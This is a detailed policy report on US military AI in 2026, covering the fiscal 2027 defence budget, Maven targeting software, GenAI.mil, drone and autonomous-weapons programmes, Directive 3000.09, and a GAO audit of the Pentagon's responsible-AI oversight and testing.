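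The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the midterm elections. *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push* (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026) reported in July that some of the plan's Republican critics in the Senate wanted more than its $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. Adam Smith, who is due to become chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wants to cap the defence budget at $1 trillion. The administration's $1.5 trillion request is 44 per cent larger than the previous year's budget, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats*. Smith's limit would therefore keep total spending close to its current level.

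Republicans could still have passed the $350 billion before January, but their own leaders doubted they would. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" on 18 November (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen". He expected any reconciliation bill to be smaller and to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

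On 2 December Trump said that the $1.5 trillion request "cannot be cut". To justify it, he claimed that China spends more than $4 trillion on its military, including subsidies. Anews' *Trump urges Congress to approve $1.5T military budget* (2026) attributes that figure only to him. By then reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

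Senate appropriators had meanwhile tried to save part of the plan by moving nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into regular appropriations in their November bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for continuing needs with one-time money and points out that the temporary funding bills Congress often passes do not extend reconciliation money. It also reports that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. Even if Congress approved the $350 billion, much of it might take years to reach a programme.

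The bill has an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. If DAWG also received the $1 billion in its base request, it would have about $4 billion, nearly 18 times its 2026 budget but 7 per cent of what the Pentagon wanted.

The $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure did much worse. New munitions contracts, which the administration had asked to fund through reconciliation, account for $40.6 billion of the bill. That leaves about $28 billion of the transferred money for everything else, so the bill cannot include the full infrastructure request.

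None of this is law yet. At the end of November, Congress had not completed any of its 12 regular spending bills, and the Senate had not passed one, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Asharq Al-Awsat's *كلفة الحرب مع إيران تعقّد حسابات الموازنة الأميركية* reported on 4 December that negotiators were discussing another extension, which would hold most Pentagon spending at its current level and leave the new Congress to decide on the $1.5 trillion. Such extensions normally prevent agencies from starting new projects. Under an extension, DAWG would probably stay near its 2026 budget.

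The annual defence authorisation bill, which sets policy and authorises programmes but does not fund them, is also unfinished. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports. Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July, fearing that a vote for a huge Pentagon budget would look like approval of the war with Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Democrats in US Senate block defense bill amid frustrations with Donald Trump*.

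Accounts of the defence bill's prospects in early December differ. Report's *Donald Trump urges Congress not to cut $1.5 trillion budget* (2026), citing the Washington Post, warns that lawmakers might fail to approve a defence bill for the first time in 65 years. *قادة الجيش الأمريكي يحذرون الكونغرس من تداعيات تأخر إقرار ميزانية الدفاع*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, cites The Hill as reporting that negotiators were close to finishing. The bill's provisions on military AI, including the proposed rewrite of the law behind the Pentagon's AI office, remain proposals until it passes.

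### What the Pentagon would protect

If Congress rejects the reconciliation money, the Pentagon will have to choose between autonomous systems and other weapons. ExecutiveGov reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said it would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to keep funding cheap drones and autonomous systems. Such a trade would be stronger evidence of commitment than the $54.6 billion request, because the Pentagon would be giving up other weapons to pay for it. But Michael said only that the Pentagon would consider it, and he did not name a weapon. Hurst and other officials have said that some priorities might have to move into regular spending bills or wait until fiscal 2028, according to MeriTalk.

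The White House sent Congress a list of programmes it wants to receive extra money or authority if lawmakers extend temporary funding. The items reported by International Business Times UK and Defense Daily are missile defence, submarines, munitions and a new battleship. The full list may include drones or AI, but nothing in these reports suggests that the administration put them ahead of traditional weapons when time was short.

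The main objections to the 2027 request have been about its size, its reliance on one-time money and the war, rather than the dangers of autonomous weapons. Senate appropriators want more drone spending in the regular budget. Democrats still want to fund the modernisation they think the Pentagon needs, according to a person familiar with their plans quoted in the Hindustan Times. Unless the new Congress takes a different view of the technology itself, it seems more likely to approve a smaller increase in funding for autonomy than to end that funding.

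## Military AI programmes now under way

Congress has yet to approve most of the money requested for 2027, but the military already uses some of the systems that money would expand. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Other programmes are prototypes, and a few are still plans. A programme's stage matters because an order to stop research would barely affect software that commanders already rely on.

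### Maven, from sensor to strike

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. In 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018. Palantir replaced it shortly afterwards and has been the main company on the project since.

The name "Maven" covers the whole project, which includes AI models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software that shows commanders the results and lets them act on them. In outline, it works like this:

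1. The system gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. Analysts check the labels and correct them where necessary.
4. For a chosen target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
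5. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects through the sensor feeds.

Much of the gain comes from the first step, which involves little AI. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has described people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

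Maven is a decision-support system because it proposes targets or plans for a human to approve, and a person orders each strike. How well that approval works as a check depends partly on how long the person has to think. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked at once and planners had probably picked some of the targets before the war began. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour. If that figure is right, human review is now the slowest part of the process, and a commander in a hurry has a reason to shorten it.

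The best public measurement of what Maven adds comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using the system could match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff. The assessment compares an exercise with a war, and it measures a team's speed, which gives little evidence of how often the team picks the wrong target. The February strike on a girls' school in Iran is a reason to want error figures too, whether or not the software caused that mistake.

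Maven added large language models later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude then powered Maven's language tools. Analysts can question the system in ordinary English and have it search documents. A former technology chief for Maven says the models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed intelligence official told Katrina Manson, who has written a book about the project, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The combined gain would be fiftyfold, but this figure relies on a single anonymous estimate.

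There is much firmer evidence that the military uses these tools in real operations. Before the war with Iran, US forces had used Maven to find enemy positions around the Red Sea. News reports also say US forces used Claude, through a Palantir system the reports do not name, in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026.

Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS extrapolates from that claim to about 80,000 users in May 2026. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. He also gave the CDAO, Stanley's office, 30 days to take over its management.

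Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that by September all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, used Maven. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The war with Iran had shown that planners needed a 90-day picture of their munitions stocks, so his office was adding supply, readiness and budget data. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*.

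All this makes Maven hard to give up, because a commander who had to stop using it would need the old systems back, and many of the people who ran them.

### Chatbots and agents

GenAI.mil, which the CDAO also runs, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Staff enter questions or documents, and a commercial model running on government systems drafts, summarises or analyses text for them. The first version could handle sensitive but unclassified information. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's deputy chief, said the office planned to add models at every level of classification, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). By September the platform also had tools from OpenAI and xAI.

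The reported number of users has grown very fast:

| When | Reported users |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million |
| July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million in one week |

The December and June figures come from Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*; the July figure comes from Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*; and the September figure comes from Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

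The user figures may not all measure the same thing. Only Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users. She also says the platform had 80,000 users at launch, whereas Stanley has used about the same number for everyone in the department who used any AI before the platform existed. The count of power users in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, is probably a better guide to people's habits. Half a million is about a quarter of the weekly total, so most people on the platform seem to use it lightly.

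Claims about what the tools achieve mostly come from the people who build them. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his team had worked with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division on an AI agent, which is software that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task. The agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another agent, which his team built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time for a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick presumably chose successes to describe, and the time savings do not show whether the output was as good.

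The Army also has a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. A total halt to military AI would cover it, though few people who want a halt have recruiting waivers in mind. This breadth helps explain why even officials who might accept a narrower proposal resist a total halt.

The line between office tools and war-fighting tools is blurred, however. Hetrick's task force builds on both GenAI.mil and Maven. At the event where Hetrick spoke, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave a hypothetical example of an AI system that could use ordinary maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which units were about to run into trouble. None of the records would contain that assessment, but it would be valuable to a rival.

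Agent Network is meant to bring AI agents to the battlefield by putting them inside command systems such as Maven. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office describes work that runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent might, for example, assemble the strike options that a Maven user now compares by hand, or suggest how to change a plan when an aircraft becomes unavailable.

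The office describes Agent Network in terms of development and experiments, so the project is at a much earlier stage than GenAI.mil. In May, four months after Hegseth made both Pace-Setting Projects, GenAI.mil was the only one of the seven that the CDAO had rolled out. If agents reach Maven, a person could still approve every strike, but the agent would have chosen which options that person saw. A rule that only requires human approval would not address this.

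### Remote-controlled and autonomous drones

The Pentagon's budget totals combine remote-controlled drones with autonomous ones, and many drones fall in between. For example, a soldier may pick the target and let software track it during the final approach, so that the attack still works if jamming cuts the drone's link to its operator.

Much of the reporting also mixes them. In May 2026 US officials told ABC News that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 "AI-powered" drones to the Middle East since the war with Iran began, Good Morning America reported. The same report mentions that Ukraine had shot down more than 1,000 Iranian-made Shahed drones, so the Army's drones were probably interceptors. In an interceptor, AI may only home in on an incoming drone after a soldier launches it. A ban on machines that search for people to attack need not cover such interceptors.

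The distinction also matters for Drone Dominance. The Pentagon could buy an enormous number of drones and have soldiers fly most of them, and a ban on autonomous weapons would then leave much of the initiative unaffected. Or it could later make the same drones more autonomous through software updates, a change that outsiders would not detect by counting drones.

### From Replicator to a new command

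In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to keep pace with China by fielding several thousand drones within about two years. The drones were to be "small, smart, cheap, and many". ABC News' *Pentagon steps on AI accelerator as age of lethal autonomy looms* reported that autumn that the initiative's funding was uncertain and its details were vague. Experts and officials largely agreed at the time that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any such weapons.

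Replicator missed its goal. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that it had fallen short of expectations and that the Pentagon was handing it to a new office, as Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) relays. Newsmax does not give the number of drones delivered, so its account cannot show how far short the initiative fell. It does give the reasons:

- Officials chose some systems that were unfinished or existed only as concepts.
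- The robotic boats from BlackSea Technologies were poorly suited to long missions.
- The Switchblade 600, a small drone that circles before diving onto its target, struggled against electronic jamming. It also cost around $100,000 each, far more than the small drones that Ukraine uses.
- Software in field exercises often failed to identify targets or to coordinate drones from several companies.
- One boat lost control when its rudder malfunctioned.

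Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, thought the programme could have been clearer about what it was doing but wasn't that bad overall. Anduril sells drones to the military, so he has reasons to judge the programme favourably.

Replicator's purchases also show how loosely people use the word "autonomous". The Switchblade, one of the initiative's main weapons, was not autonomous in the strict sense, because an operator picks its target and can call off the attack.

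A Pentagon analysis found that many of Replicator's systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed their satellite navigation and communications, as China probably would in a war in the Pacific. A drone that loses its link can go home, crash or carry on by itself. Jamming therefore gives engineers a reason to build in more autonomy, even if no one wants machines making decisions. Every military that expects jamming faces the same pressure, whatever its officials say about human control.

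DAWG took over under Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver a reliable fleet. In January 2026, DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, opened a $100 million competition. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months. Software turns an operator's spoken order into digital instructions, which the swarm's drones carry out together in the air and at sea. The early phases focus on software, real-world tests follow, and the later phases add finding and eventually attacking targets.

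Several defence officials told Bloomberg that they were worried about putting generative AI into weapons. They wanted it only to translate commands, not to control how the drones behave. OpenAI's plans fit that preference. It is competing through a partner company and limiting its contribution to functions such as voice control, while SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working on the whole project. The officials' proposal would restrict how engineers build the swarm but would not stop them from building it.

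The CDAO's Swarm Forge is better understood as a way of finding tactics than as a weapon. It brings elite military units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with or against AI, then expands the ones that work.

On 30 September Hegseth announced a permanent organisation for this work, the Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM). *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities", presumably meaning it could buy equipment and train people much as the Army or Navy does. Hegseth said that no single type of drone wins wars and that Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt.

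The Pentagon wants to establish the command by 1 October 2027, but needs legislation from Congress, which Democrats will control from January. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt is testing how soldiers and companies could change equipment together in quick cycles. Owen West, who directs the Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

Vincent also reports that each military department is introducing new job categories so that people can build careers in autonomous warfare. That could matter more in the long run than the command's name, because a president would find it much harder to close a command with its own budget, promotions and supporters in Congress than a small project office.

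If the plan holds, three organisations will have been responsible for the drone effort in just over four years. The Pentagon has so far responded to each failure by reorganising and asking for more money.

### AI pilots

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for early and risky research, has tested AI pilots in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can run experimental software. The AI pilots learned to dogfight by trial and error in simulated combat. In a simulator contest in August 2020, one of them beat an experienced human F-16 pilot in all five rounds, but it had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real pilot has.

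AI agents first flew a real aircraft, the X-62A, in December 2022, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the AI-controlled X-62A flew at close range against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA announced this in April 2024 and said the safety pilots aboard had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. The flights showed that an AI pilot could manoeuvre hard near another aircraft without breaking safety rules, but they did not establish whether it would beat a good human pilot outside a simulator.

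The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters and carry weapons or sensors, are closer to operational use. In April 2024, the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. First flights mostly test whether an aircraft flies properly, so they are weak evidence of how well its software would perform in combat.

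The Air Force says people will decide when these aircraft use their weapons. If it keeps to that, a ban on autonomous weapons would limit the aircraft's software without ending the programme. A rival could not check that limit by looking at the aircraft.

### Three projects from the auditors' sample

The ten AI projects in the GAO's October 2026 report include an armoured vehicle, a system for coordinating drones and a tool for cyber operations. Officials told the GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. In late 2023, the Associated Press reported more than 800 unclassified AI projects, presumably using a different definition.

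The Army plans to fit its future infantry fighting vehicle, the XM-30, with AI sensors that detect and track enemy drones in real time, according to a summary of the GAO's findings in Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026). The sensors would give the crew an earlier warning, and the crew would decide how to respond. The Army will also be able to operate the vehicle by remote control with nobody inside, which would not necessarily make it autonomous.

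The sensors depend on the XM-30, a vehicle that has been slow to arrive. The Army cancelled two earlier attempts to replace its Bradley vehicles, which date from 1981. In February 2026 Army leaders declined to sign the papers to move the XM-30 into its next formal stage. Feickert and Holcombe explain in *The U.S. Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* that the leaders did not want to commit to one design or a slow purchasing process. General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall delivered their first prototypes at the end of August and on 1 September. Soldiers of the 1st Cavalry Division are due to test vehicles until March 2027, and the Army expects to choose one company by June.

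Congress still faces the question of whether the XM-30 will carry its own protection against drones. The Army could end up with a vehicle whose sensors spot drones well but whose crew has limited means of stopping them.

*CHAOS.* Special Operations Command is developing this system so that air and sea drones from different manufacturers can operate together autonomously, which Replicator's software struggled to do. A common system would let the military add a new company's drones without rebuilding the rest of the fleet. It would also make autonomy easier to spread, because an improvement to the shared software could reach many kinds of drone at once.

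*Cyber Command's agents.* Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a set of AI agents for cyber operations. The agents will gather information from many sources into one interface based on a large language model, so that operators do not have to search each source separately. The report on the project does not specify whether the operations are defensive, offensive or both. Much of the information would be useful for either, which is one reason a limit on offensive cyber AI would be difficult to write.

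Intelligence agencies already use AI to find military objects in satellite images and video. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents for small units that lose contact with headquarters, and the Space Force plans to use AI to tell disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit.

### Many owners, and ordinary delays

Whether a pause by AI companies would affect these programmes depends on whether they use the companies' frontier models. The last column of this table is partly an inference from how each system works:

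| Programme | Who runs it | Stage in late 2026 | Does it need frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | CDAO | Used in combat | For its language tools |
| GenAI.mil | CDAO | In everyday use | Yes |
| Agent Network | CDAO | Experiments | Probably |
| Voice-controlled swarms | DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit | Development | For understanding orders |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Air Force | Flying prototypes | Probably not |
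| XM-30 sensors | Army | Planned | Probably not |
| CHAOS | Special Operations Command | Development | Unclear |
| Cyber agents | Cyber Command | Development | Probably |

A company pause would mainly hold back the chatbots and agents. The programmes closest to autonomous weapons would probably lose the least.

These programmes have been late for familiar reasons. Replicator was delayed by immature technology and poor choices of equipment. Army leaders put off the XM-30 decision to keep their options open, and the Army turned down AI targeting software for the vehicle because of its price. In April 2025 the GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan for connecting commanders and weapons across the forces. CSIS notes that Maven is now central to that plan. At the conference covered by Defense One, Stanley said it could take 18 months between a call for proposals and permission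 to run the resulting software on military networks. His office is trying to shorten every step.

None of these accounts attributes a delay to the danger of the technology. The clearest signs of deliberate restraint are conditions on use, such as having a person approve a strike or keeping generative AI away from a drone's controls. The officials who favour those conditions work on the programmes and want the programmes to succeed.

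To halt all military AI development, a president would have to stop the work of at least half a dozen organisations, each with its own contractors and reasons to ask for an exception. DARPA's research would be easier to stop than Maven, because no commander depends on the research yet, while every combatant command now uses Maven and depends on it.

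## Rules, audits and tests inside the Pentagon

Besides the conditions that officials set on individual programmes, the Pentagon has formal rules for AI, most of which it wrote itself. None of them halts development or bans autonomous weapons. They set out who must approve a weapon, what designers should aim for and what testers should check. They therefore limit the military only if someone uses them to refuse or change a system.

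### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It was first issued in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

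The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander who sends a weapon into a particular area for a set time, knowing what it will attack there, may have exercised enough judgement. Many people who call for "human control" want something stricter.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, who review them twice:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
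2. Before the military fields it, the policy chief and the vice chairman review it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

The reviewers look for evidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who is trying to fool it. They also check that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't.

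Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, although they still need ordinary approval, testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks while an operator supervises, such as the Phalanx gun on Navy ships;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

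The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for drones. To qualify, an uncrewed system that loses its link to the operator must not select new targets for itself. A drone that keeps flying towards the target its operator chose can meet this condition. The makers of a drone that looks for another target after an enemy jams it would need senior approval, which at least adds a delay.

The directive covers weapons, but not cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or software that only proposes targets. A commander could therefore work through a thousand Maven targets in a day without the software needing senior review. The Pentagon's strategy documents emphasise that decisions remain with military leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But they do not set a minimum time for considering each target.

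The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" but not the legal review. Senator Slotkin's bill would make waivers harder to get by requiring the Secretary's personal signature.

Congress monitors the directive but has not made it law, so the Secretary can still rewrite it without congressional approval. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers.

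Hegseth did not do so in his January 2026 memo, but he put Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of setting up the Barrier Removal Board. Michael is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and the CDAO now reports to him as well. He therefore has to speed up AI, remove obstacles to it and help decide whether some of the riskiest projects should begin. He may do this carefully, but these combined duties give him little reason to reject a project.

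### What binds by law

The other rules range from memos to statutes, and the difference matters more since January because the new board cannot waive a statute.

| Rule | Form | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon directive | The Secretary can rewrite it; the Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review |
| Ethical principles (2020) and Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Memos | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
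| Human control of nuclear use | Pentagon policy and a statement in the fiscal 2025 act | Only Congress can repeal the statement, but it carries no penalty |
| AI security and assessment rules | Fiscal 2026 act | Congress |
| Operational testing of major weapons | Law | Congress |

The US military was the first to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to CDAO's *Responsible AI*. Under its five principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", which covers the ability to switch systems off, comes closest to a provision for halting AI. Six tenets turn the principles into areas of work: governance, the trust of the troops, buying and developing AI, setting requirements, cooperation with outside partners, and training staff. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway then divided the work into 64 tasks.

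The clearest limit on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. A later president can replace a posture review, but Congress would have to repeal its own statement. That statement uses the word "should", however, and leaves room for AI to help analyse warnings or plan strikes. No commander has publicly asked to let software launch nuclear weapons, so the limit is weak evidence that the Pentagon would accept limits on AI it does want.

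The fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, binds the Pentagon more directly. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, summarises its main AI provisions:

- Section 1512 gives the department 180 days to write a policy on AI security and governance. The policy must deal with tampering, data leaks and "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads.
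- Section 1513 requires security standards for AI technologies, built on the rules that defence contractors already follow.
- Section 1533 orders a team from across the department, due by June 2026, to set standards for how AI models should perform, how to test them and what principles should govern their ethical use.
- Sections 1534 and 1535 create isolated environments for trying out AI and a committee on its future.

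Courtney, a Navy engineering officer writing in his own name, treats these provisions as guardrails around a memo that mostly demands speed. The guardrails are administrative. The Pentagon must write a security policy and a testing framework, but none of the provisions he describes forbids a type of weapon or bars the use of a model that fails an assessment. The law requires ethical principles, for instance, but leaves their content to the department.

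Congress could have added firmer conditions in the fiscal 2027 act, but it had not finished that bill by early December.

### The audit of October 2026

Senators asked the GAO in 2024 to find out how the Pentagon was carrying out its responsible AI guidance. For the report that GAO published on 14 October 2026, auditors surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Most of the detailed answers appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

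| What GAO asked about | Answers for the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it; 3 did not know |
| Requirements that match the tenets | 4 reported none |
| An oversight body in written guidance | 9 had one or had begun to set one up |
| Oversight activities in written guidance | 7 had taken steps |

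Finding risks is part of what a careful team should do, so the fact that six teams identified them is not necessarily alarming. The four that found none may have had safe projects, or may not have looked very hard. Readers can't tell which group did better without knowing what the risks were and what anyone did about them.

The answers about requirements are more troubling. A requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, which engineers and testers work from. If it omits the tenets, nobody building or testing the system has to show that it meets them. News reports differ slightly on what the four officials said. According to KJZZ, the requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that no requirement for those projects matched them. Either way, a missing requirement doesn't show that a system broke a tenet, because a team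 could monitor its software well without being required to.

Some of the ten projects were still at an early stage, so the officials who did not know about monitoring may not have planned that far ahead. Not knowing would be harder to excuse for a system close to use, because a model can become less accurate as conditions change, a problem known as model drift.

The sample of ten projects is also very small, at less than 3 per cent of the 378 uses of AI that the CDAO counted, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher. Taking one project from each of ten organisations adds variety, but it gives a small agency as much weight as the Army. GAO cautions that the results don't show how common the problems are across the department. Project officials also had some reason to describe their own projects favourably, so the admission by four of them that no requirements matched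 the tenets is more believable.

The survey's timing also limits its results. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, before Hegseth put speed ahead of "imperfect alignment" in his January 2026 memo. GAO updated its project summaries to March 2026 but did not publish a second round of answers that would show whether oversight improved or worsened after the memo.

### Three people and a council without a charter

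GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for responsible AI at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office reorganised after its move under Michael in August 2025. According to Federal News Network, Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's deputy chief, defends the move because it lets the office concentrate on delivering AI. Some analysts had warned that the move could push AI work aside but, judging by the empty posts, oversight suffered instead.

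Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still unfinished by April 2026. That count weights every task equally, although building a testing system takes far more work than hiring one person. One of the first tasks the Pentagon completed was choosing people to lead responsible AI in each part of the department.

Those people were supposed to work together through the Responsible AI Working Council, which did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said other work, including guidance for generative AI, had taken priority. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that they thought cooperation would have eased. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force, for example, had trouble learning what others had done when it was trying to set up its own oversight.

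GAO wants the council to have a charter that sets out who does what and how often the council meets. In its 2022 plan, the Department of Defense had already told the council to formalise its role through a charter, but four years later the council still had none.

Other survey respondents described practical obstacles. A Marine Corps official reported that the tools for checking AI were not available on classified networks, where much of the most sensitive work takes place. An Air Force official complained that companies kept too much about their models secret, including data and algorithms. More staff at the CDAO could help with the first problem, but the second depends on what the Pentagon demands in its contracts.

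The Pentagon agreed to write the charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Its record with similar advice is poor. GAO had earlier told it to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and the Pentagon only partly agreed. In August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. A year after that promise, it had sent GAO no further information.

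### Testing with half the staff

An official could most easily find a reason to hold a system back during testing. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until it has completed operational tests. Many AI systems are not covered by this requirement, however, because the Pentagon can buy software through a faster process that does not treat it as a major programme.

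In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He called the work he was cutting redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. About half as many people now have to carry out the same legal duties. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own testers, so some work may well have been duplicated. But those testers work for the services that want the weapons, which is the problem Congress had tried to solve.

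The cut came less than six months after the office issued the Pentagon's manual for testing AI in weapons. As Courtney explains, the manual requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well on images it had already seen and fail on new ones. This independence is difficult to guarantee with a commercial model, because its maker may not disclose the training data. The Air Force official made a similar complaint to GAO.

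Testers are also meant to build an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. Each service decides how much evidence is enough. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has AI that predicts when an engine will need maintenance. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would have to start again and could ignore the Air Force's results. Courtney wants common standards, which might speed up testing and make it harder for a weak case to pass.

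He sees a bigger conflict over how long authorisation takes. The services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, while Hegseth wants new models available within 30 days of release. The Army may need separate authorisations for an office network and for equipment in the field. Some of the authorisation time goes on unnecessary paperwork, but a 30-day limit would also leave less time to find faults. With frequent releases, a new model could arrive before testers understood the last one.

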